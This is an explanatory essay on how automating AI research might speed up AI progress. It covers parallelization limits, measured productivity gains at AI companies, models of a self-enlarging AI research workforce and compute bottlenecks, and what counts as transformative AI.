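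AutomatedCorp's extra workers multiply its useful effort by 3.2, and their speed multiplies it by another 50, for a total of 160, before counting their higher quality. Greenblatt and Lifland still expect progress to go only about 20 times faster, because the company has no more chips than before. It has the equivalent of one H100 per researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. If a 160-fold increase in labor gives a 20-fold speedup, each doubling of labor speeds up progress by about 50%. Whether labor can replace experimental compute to that extent is disputed.

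### Are the two moves really alike?

The comparison is useful against the view that SlowCorp would barely function but AutomatedCorp wouldn't be much faster than NormalCorp. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why the value of better labor drops off at just the level companies have now. Greenblatt and Lifland consider several possible explanations.

A week may be an unnaturally short time for research, because people need to get to know a problem before they can make progress. A similar effect could favor AutomatedCorp, since 50 uninterrupted years may be worth more than 50 times as much as one year. But Greenblatt and Lifland think the shortness of SlowCorp's week matters more, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computation.

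SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and raises everyone else to their level. If a few outstanding people produce most of the ideas, losing them would hurt a company more than gaining thousands like them would help.

Another possibility is that a real company already balances its spending between chips and staff. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a farmer who would grow far less wheat with 100 times less water, but not much more with 100 times more water and the same land. They doubt that this matters much for AI. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current boom, and researchers have kept making progress throughout. Companies also can't hire employees who think 50 times faster, at any salary, so they have had no pressure to find the right balance of speed and chips.

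The argument ends with a thought experiment about aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and have only median-quality researchers. To those aliens, an ordinary human company would look much like AutomatedCorp. Without a specific reason to think that returns to labor fall off at the human level, people have no more basis than the aliens for assuming that faster researchers would make little difference.

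The most damaging objection in the replies is that AI research could have adapted to conditions like SlowCorp's. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher, and its staff couldn't finish a normal large training run within their week. A commenter argues that it would fail mainly because AI research has developed around a very different ratio of people to chips. If researchers had always been this scarce, companies would have learned to finish training runs in a day and to automate the routine comparison of settings. SlowCorp would then do better and the factor of ten would shrink, though the commenter couldn't picture that world well enough to say by how much. The objection matters because the guess about SlowCorp is the thought experiment's only support for the lower bound of ten.

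Another commenter thinks progress is limited by the number of experiments close to the size of the best current models, rather than by total compute. Models have grown along with total compute, so the number of these experiments may not have risen much. The commenter doubts that researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on systems the size of GPT-2, however many experiments they ran. Someone replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, and run many experiments near that scale. The final model would use perhaps a thousand times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter agreed that this strategy was plausible. It would be worthwhile if research at the smaller scale went many times faster.

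A third reader worries about duplication. A thousand AI research groups might discover the same 20 insights 50 times over, so this reader considers a tenfold speedup likelier than a 20-fold one. The response in the thread is that even with an exponent of 0.4, the harshest its author had heard of, 50 times as many workers would still be worth about five times the effort. (The original post assumes an even harsher 0.3.)

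The skeptic's figure of ten is consistent with the rather extreme assumption that the extra copies contribute nothing. AutomatedCorp's labor would still rise 50-fold from speed alone, and if each doubling of labor speeds up progress by about 50%, as before, progress would be ten times faster. Most of the forecast therefore depends on how fast the workers are, so overestimating their speed is a much worse mistake than overestimating their number.

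Another comment suggests that the disagreement is about how research improvements depend on one another. Extra workers have little to do if improvements form a long, narrow chain, but if there are many routes to the same goal, they can try several at once and work around a slow step. The commenter recommends building small models of these networks of discoveries. A reply argues that it would be more informative to look at how much AI research already happens in parallel.

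### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there is a limit to how much extra workers can speed up research. An exponent of 0.3 greatly reduces the benefit of adding workers but implies no such limit, because every tenfold increase in their number still doubles the useful effort.

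Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

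He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing up their work and combining the results. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. At any time, the technology limits how many researchers a project can use.

Suppose AutomatedCorp could use only 10,000 researchers at once, so that the other 190,000 added nothing. With an exponent of 0.3 up to that ceiling, the larger workforce would multiply effort by 1.3 relative to NormalCorp, instead of 3.2. The workers' speed would bring the total to about 66 times NormalCorp's effort, compared with 160 times before, and adding more copies wouldn't raise it.

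The ceiling can rise as research improves the tools. Trammell distinguishes three possibilities for a workforce that keeps growing after AI has automated research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the ceiling never gets in the way and the usual models hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, though it takes longer.
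- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

AI research faces limits like the factory's. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but can't shorten each run indefinitely. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across the promising directions.

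Identical copies of a model are bad at spreading out across different approaches. Even if every copy were as brilliant as Einstein, Trammell writes, they would tend to share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this a severe limitation of present systems but not a permanent one, because artificial networks are far easier to alter than brains. With enough investment, developers might build AI teams that are more varied than human ones.

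In other ways, AI teams may be much easier to coordinate. A new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, while a new employee needs months of training on top of years of education. Copies can pass on code and complete experimental records directly. They also presumably wouldn't leave to found a rival company and repeat the same research in secret. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling a lot at once. If the workforce kept growing quickly, it could still reach the new ceiling later.

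The argument shows that there must be a limit, but nobody knows where it is. A limit of 10,000 researchers would undermine many of the headcounts in AI forecasts, while a limit of 10 billion would not affect most of them. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organize them. That history is weak evidence about workforces thousands of times larger.

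He suggests measuring the limit directly. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and record how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. The researchers could then improve the software that coordinates the agents and see how far that point moves. Keeping the time fixed and starting every group from the same place would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of improvements getting harder to find as a problem nears its limits.

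The results might overstate how much larger groups would speed up frontier research. NanoGPT experiments need little compute and give clear scores, so a large group can quickly try many ideas and keep whatever works. A group developing a frontier model could run only a few full-sized tests and would have to agree on which ones to run.

### Measured speedups so far

Estimated speedups at real companies are much smaller than these forecasts, and most come from judgment or surveys. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that AI tools in April were as useful to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. He thought the benefit at Google DeepMind was considerably smaller. His estimates cover designing software and meeting with colleagues as well as writing code.

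On many individual tasks, AI reduced the human time needed by a factor of 3 to 10. The overall gain was smaller, partly because the code was sloppier and people understood it less well, and partly because people had changed what they worked on. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten. If the dashboard wasn't worth ten hours, the engineer would never have built it without AI, so the company hasn't gained nine hours of useful work. Greenblatt therefore asks how much faster someone would have to work before they'd be willing to give up AI tools. He thinks asking people how much longer their current work would take without AI could give answers of 3 to 20 times for the same tools.

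He estimated that AI progress as a whole sped up to only 1.15 to 1.2 times its previous rate. Engineering is only part of research labor, and labor is only one input to algorithmic progress, alongside compute for experiments. Algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress. Those figures imply a progress multiplier, as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it, of about 1.2 to 1.3.

Employees' estimates are higher. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February the median Anthropic researcher said Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The April survey gave an average of 4. Todd doubts the size of these gains because the survey was informal and overrepresented heavy users. An earlier METR study also found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them. Todd finds Greenblatt's 1.6 more believable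 than the survey's 4.

Outside the AI companies, large gains early in a process have also shrunk by the end of it. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. The article also notes that there had been no explosion of new economics papers by June 2026.

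AI companies have better access to the relevant evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. But so far, companies have mostly published figures on how much they use AI and how busy their researchers are. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, although its computing power had also grown a great deal. Researchers were also asking for less technical help on one of the main internal support channels, which suggests that agents had removed at least one delay. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as such measures, because researchers would spend more and more of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate.

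Use of agents has continued to grow. In August, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By November, some were using as much as $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). This spending on AI labor would rise in the same way even if most of the extra agents were duplicating one another's work.

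Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made the newest estimate of the effect on progress, inferring a factor of about 1.7 from METR's November findings about Anthropic. If algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress, this implies a multiplier on algorithmic progress of about 1.9 to 2.2, up from Greenblatt's 1.2 to 1.3 in April. The increase may be exaggerated, because Greenblatt started from the productivity of engineers while METR started from the performance of models, which may have improved for other reasons.

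If the November estimate is right, Anthropic already has about half the multiplier that *AI 2027* gives its company for early 2027, even though Anthropic's AI workers can't yet replace its engineers. Such a large effect from a much weaker workforce would fit the idea that the first AI workers help most and millions more add relatively little.

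## Whether an AI research workforce would keep enlarging itself

AI that does AI research can also enlarge its own workforce. Suppose a million AI researchers find a way to halve the computation each copy needs. The same chips can then run two million researchers, who start on the next halving. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, but twice as many researchers are now looking for it. If their number grows faster than the difficulty, progress keeps accelerating on the same hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows even as the workforce grows.

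No one has yet built an AI research workforce that can enlarge itself without people. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI couldn't yet design and develop its successor without people. Most models of a self-enlarging AI workforce start at the point when AI can do this.

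### A bigger workforce and harder problems

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. The pace of later doublings depends on how many papers each one takes.

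| Papers for each doubling | First three doublings, in papers | First three doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many as the last | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

In the last row, the infinite series of doubling times adds up to eight months, at which point the toy model has infinitely many researchers. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before anything like that happens.

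The three cases differ in their returns to research effort (*r*), the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, *r* is about 0.63 in the first row, 1 in the second and 1.7 in the third.

### The standard equation

Most published models of the loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress across a whole economy:

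d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the effective amount of research labor. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the workforce stays the same size, a β of 0 gives steady percentage growth, while a β of 1 gives the same absolute gain every month, so the percentage growth rate falls over time. λ is the parallelization exponent.

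As long as people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, *E* depends on *A*. If *A* measures how cheaply the software can run a researcher of fixed ability, doubling *A* doubles the number of researchers on the same chips. So *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*, and the equation becomes:

d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

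The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β. In this model *r* = λ/β, so the condition is equivalent to *r* being above 1.

The table gives example headcounts for a company that starts with a million AI researchers and has a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson suppose that software might double in a month when AI first takes over the research. The table assumes that it does, that parallel work carries no penalty (λ = 1), and that the company uses every improvement to run more copies.

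| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Workers after ten months | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 32 million | Slower and slower |
| 1 | Equally long | 1 billion | Steady |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Infinite after 5.6 months, according to the equation | Runaway until something stops it |

Even when *r* is 0.7, the workforce grows 32-fold in ten months. A forecast of tens of millions of AI researchers therefore doesn't depend on a software intelligence explosion, although a forecast of trillions on the same chips might.

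In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that when *A* measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the workers become more numerous but not smarter. He regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since a company could also use its researchers to make the models more capable.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

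Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates, with central figures of 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to include capability improvements and improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because rapidly growing hardware had helped past researchers.

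Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. However, paper counts leave out ideas from neighboring fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision research.

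Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing budget after the release of ChatGPT. In continuously compounded terms, staff grew by 0.85 a year, compute spending by 1.3 and software efficiency by about 1.1. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so total inputs grew by 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96.

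For language models, one method gives nearly 2 and the other slightly less than 1. The second method is incomplete too, because it leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI benefits from. If academic research has grown more slowly than OpenAI, including it would raise the estimate.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation:

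- Averaged over three fields of AI, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39.
- Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76% as long.
- For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. They round this up to nine.
- The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about how fast software is improving now. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

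By then, the company would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

The most questionable input is the λ of 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so parallel work carries no penalty and extra researchers make one another more productive. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio between them is about right.

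A good estimate of the ratio isn't enough to predict when the acceleration would happen, because its speed depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues didn't publish results for other values of λ. The table below shows results recalculated with their formula, keeping *r* at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | Time until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
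|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.0 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |
| 0.3 | 72 months | 900 billion-fold |

With λ at 0.5, the tenfold pace arrives more than two years later. The software efficiency gain needed to reach it, shown in the last column, may matter more than the delay. If all the gains go into running more copies, a 370-fold improvement turns 7 million workers into 2.6 billion on the same chips. A 15 million-fold improvement would turn them into about 100 trillion, and it's much less clear that software could ever become that efficient. If it couldn't, progress at a company with an *r* of 1.39 would speed up somewhat and then level off without reaching the tenfold pace.

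The times in the table also depend on the starting pace. Chan and colleagues start from the present rate of software progress, but switching from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones might raise that rate immediately. If the first doubling took one month, every time in the table would be divided by 4.5. Progress would then become ten times faster than its new starting pace in about four months with λ at 1.40, or ten months with λ at 0.5.

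### Waiting for the next model

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. A frontier training run can now take three months or more, so the company couldn't keep to this schedule if each doubling required a new model.

Ord calls the time each trip around the loop takes the "generation time", and shows that growth can't become infinite by any particular date unless this time shrinks toward zero. Progress can still be extremely fast if it doesn't. Suppose a new model appears every three months, and successive models multiply the workforce by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year the workforce is 1,024 times as large, and if the multipliers keep doubling, it grows by a far larger factor the following year. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the workforce is still finite on every date.

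Ord argues that researchers tend to miss such cases because, in the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. If d*A*/d*t* instead equals *A* × log(*A*), for example, the growth rate keeps rising forever but *A* never becomes infinite.

Eth and Davidson think training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't require a new training run. More efficient training can also shorten the runs. If researchers made training 30 times more efficient, for example, they could finish each run in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much compute.

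### More workers and more tasks

The calculations so far assume that AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli instead models a company where people always do some of it, and where the tasks complement one another, so that doing more of one can't fully make up for doing less of another. In this model, AI can become more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, so that the same chips supply more labor for the tasks it can already do.

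A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. Suppose 1,000 human researchers work with AI that can do 90% of the tasks. Even with an unlimited supply of AI labor, the tasks left to people would limit the company to:

maximum research capacity = *L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here *L* is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the 1,000 people and their unlimited AI could do the work of about 370,000 researchers. If AI could do only half the tasks, the maximum would be about 5,900. To raise this maximum without hiring, the company needs more capable AI.

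If efficiency stays fixed and the chips supply AI labor worth 9,000 researchers, the company can't have more than 10,000 researchers' worth of labor in total, however many new tasks the AI learns. Learning a new task only spreads the same AI labor more thinly. In this model, better efficiency enlarges the AI workforce, as population growth enlarges a human one.

Tadepalli estimates a separate value of *r* for each kind of improvement, and both have to be above 1.

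- **Efficiency returns: 1.07.** Efficiency has grown by about 0.92 a year and research labor by 0.86, again in continuously compounded terms, and this is their ratio. Each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the pace from falling.
- **Capability returns: 3.45.** This comes from METR's time horizons, after removing the part of their growth that came from extra training compute. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Each doubling of research effort therefore raises the ceiling 11-fold.

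When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In 37%, only capability improved fast enough, so AI came to do nearly every research task, but the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips grew more and more slowly. In 7%, only efficiency improved fast enough, so AI labor became plentiful, but the tasks reserved for people then slowed research down. Neither condition held in the remaining 7%.

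Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

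Three of Tadepalli's four sources put efficiency growth between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth puts it at 0.09, which would reduce the efficiency returns to about 0.1. That source explained a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed all but a factor of 2.6 to innovations that save a lot of compute in large training runs but little in small ones. If most software progress depends on scale in this way, researchers with a fixed stock of chips may have far fewer improvements left to find.

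### Whether labor can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Many skeptics consider limits on this compute the main obstacle. A growing AI workforce would have to share the same chips to test its ideas.

How much this matters depends on whether labor and compute are substitutes or complements. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a version of the standard formula in which the two are moderately complementary. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

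Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion in each case. In the notation used above, with γ as the weight of compute in research:

| Labor and compute are | Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Above 1 | λ > β |
| In between | Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Complements | Below 1 | β < 0 |

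The first condition is the familiar requirement that *r* be above 1. In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight for compute cuts *r* to a third. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all their other estimates fall below 1 too. The last condition would require improvements to get *easier* to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because then even a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion.

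To find out which case applies, Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company adjusted its mix of compute and staff as the relative prices of the two changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Economists expect this pattern when two inputs are substitutes, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

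They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, not just compute in general. These models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, as they would if experiments and labor were complements. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

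The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and I don't think they can settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their method also implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost only around $30 million, when the company spent about $1 billion on it in 2024. This error could affect the elasticity only if it changed over time.

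The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. Labor and compute are no longer clear substitutes in this check, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

### Ways around the shortage of compute

The most direct reply to the compute objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers double the efficiency of training, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so labor and experiments grow together. In that case, the workforce could keep enlarging itself even if the two are strong complements.

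This works only if the experiments stay the same size. If the company uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models, and has to test ideas on models almost as capable, each experiment uses as many chips as before. The company could instead keep its models' capability fixed for a while and focus on making them more efficient. It would then have more workers, though not more capable ones.

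Another reply is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But a thousandfold reduction in compute helps only once, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to keep the loop accelerating as models grow. Research described in Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* suggests that this may be hard, because the algorithms that help most at large scale also tend to take the most compute to find and validate.

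Better research taste would also help, as would methods that need few experiments. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show how much either would help, because they model all researchers as equally skilled and equally fast.

Even if all these replies failed, the number of AI workers could still rise steeply at first. Suppose β were about 1 and unlimited labor immediately raised software progress to 30 times today's rate, the maximum possible. A million AI workers would become about 56 million in the first year. Their number would only double in the second year, because the same absolute gain would be a much smaller percentage of a larger total. By then, adding researchers would barely speed up research.

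### Growth with more chips, and the limit of software

All these results hold the stock of chips fixed, which is reasonable for a few months but not for several years. If hardware grows as well, a workforce with *r* below 1 doesn't have to fade. Replacing *E* = *kA* with *E* = *kCA*, where *C* is the amount of computing power, and solving for a constant growth rate gives:

doublings of the workforce for each doubling of hardware = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

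With an *r* of 0.5, the workforce doubles twice for each doubling of hardware. If hardware grew fourfold a year, the number of AI workers would eventually grow at a steady 16-fold a year. An *r* of 0.7 would give roughly 100-fold growth. These rates are probably too high, because the formula ignores limits on experiments and on parallel work. Steady growth is therefore more likely than in the fixed-chip models, where it requires *r* to be exactly 1.

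The workforce would keep enlarging itself only as long as software could keep improving. Chan and colleagues agree with Eth and Davidson that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what a given set of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. They expect developers to train such systems with far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

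Once software reached its efficiency limit, the workforce could grow only by adding chips. If software could become at most 1,000 times more efficient, a million AI workers on fixed hardware could grow to no more than a billion. A higher *r* would get them there sooner but wouldn't raise that maximum.

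## Whether the end state would be transformative on any timescale

An AI workforce might reach its full size in two years or in thirty. How much the date matters depends partly on the meaning of "transformative", which some writers use for the size of a change and others for its speed. A world with a billion expert workers on computer chips would arguably be unrecognizable on either timescale, and so transformative in the first sense.

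### Two meanings of "transformative"

The best-known definition is about size. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
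- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016. It has to do them unaided and at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

AI could be transformative under this definition without matching people at everything. A system that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would qualify if it sped up science enough. Neither version of the definition sets a deadline for the transformation.

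Readers often miss that the comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high bar. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) separates several levels of societal transformation, since AI could have effects worth calling transformative that still fall far short of Karnofsky's standard.

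Economists more often ask how fast output would grow. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes growth of 20% a year or more as explosive, and other work uses a threshold of 30%. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

The same future can meet one of the two standards but not the other. Suppose AI eventually makes the world 100 times richer, which would surely meet Karnofsky's standard. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, calculate that reaching that level in 30 years would take growth of 16.6% a year. Over a century, it would take only 4.7% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive.

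The industrial revolution would fail the growth test. According to Inference Magazine, the steam engine added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years and 0.38% a year for another 20, a total gain of about 12% over four decades. So the claim that AI would be transformative on any timescale has to be about the size of the change rather than its speed.

### The argument in three premises

The claim rests on three premises:

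1. At some date, a very large workforce of expert-level AI will exist.
2. That workforce will be able to do most valuable cognitive work.
3. A shortage of cognitive labor is the main thing limiting progress.

If all three are true, progress speeds up enormously once the workforce exists, and the world changes at least as much as it did in the industrial revolution. This doesn't require a software intelligence explosion, because the workforce could build up slowly as companies bought more chips.

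Leaving out the date makes the argument harder to refute, since no missed forecast can count against it. It also makes the argument less useful, because a government would prepare very differently for 2028 than for 2056.

### A forecast without superhuman research taste

Good evidence for the first premise comes from a model that omits most of the factors behind the fastest forecasts. Thomas Kwa built it in about 15 hours and published it in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He based it on the AI Futures Model but cut the parameters from 33 to eight.

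Two equations do most of the work:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*E* ÷ (*C* × *S*))ᵛ)

Here *S* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of human research labor, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The equations feed into each other:

- People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do 90% of them, people crowd into the remaining tenth, which gets ten times as much human labor as before.
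- That labor and the available computing power improve the software, with diminishing returns to each (α and ζ). Improvements also get harder to find (β).
- Better software and more chips raise effective compute, *C* × *S*, which lets AI do more of the tasks. *E* is the level at which AI can do half of them, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises from there.

Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses. He assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. He also assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterward, and that human research labor doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year.

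He deliberately makes several assumptions that slow the forecast down. He assumes that AI never automates all of the research, however capable it becomes, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others. He also assumes that capability doesn't accelerate by itself in the way that superexponential time horizons imply. Finally, he leaves out superhuman research taste, so AI never chooses experiments better than the best person could.

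Kwa acknowledges that one of his assumptions instead makes progress faster, because it lets labor and computing power replace each other more easily than in the AI Futures Model. He also assumes that AI is never the slow part of a task it can do. That seems generous if a company has too few chips to run all the agents it wants.

In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. By 2035, most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher than at the start, and software that is 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient. Kwa describes this as "clearly transformative AI". He has to assume both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to get a 99% date after 2036, unless someone deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls. Progress could stall if, for example, growth in chips and staff slowed around 2030 and companies found no new ways to improve their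 models.

It's easy to misread "research output" in these results. It means the combined contribution of labor and computing power to better AI software, and it doesn't count discoveries in medicine or physics. Most of the increase also comes from chips. With α at 0.2 and ζ at 0.7, near the middle of Kwa's ranges, the growth by 2035 breaks down roughly as follows:

- Computing power grows about 1,000-fold, which multiplies research output by 125.
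- Human research labor grows 14-fold, which multiplies it by 1.7.
- Automation rises from 37% of tasks to 99%, which multiplies it by 2.3.

The product is nearly 500, well inside Kwa's range, but automation contributes only a factor of 2.3. The model therefore supports the claim that extremely capable AI is likely by the mid-2030s even without a runaway loop. It gives much less support to claims about the wider world, because Kwa doesn't model the rest of the economy. He also can't test the model against the past, since AI did so little of the research before 2025.

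Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, about five years before Kwa's median for his somewhat different milestone. That gap would matter greatly to a government but hardly at all to someone arguing about the eventual outcome.

### How much of the valuable work AI could do

Epoch AI raised an objection to its own estimate of 7 million digital workers. The world's working population is at least a hundred times larger, so the AI workers wouldn't produce explosive growth even if each could fully replace a person.

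Epoch AI also replied that if the 7 million worked mainly on AI research, they would far outnumber the people doing it now and might speed up progress enough to multiply their own numbers. A simpler reply is that the objection applies to 2025 hardware. In an end state with 100 million experts running at 10 times human speed, the experts would do the work of a billion people. If they ran nonstop while people worked 40 hours a week, they would do the work of 4.2 billion, more than the roughly 3.5 billion people who have jobs today.

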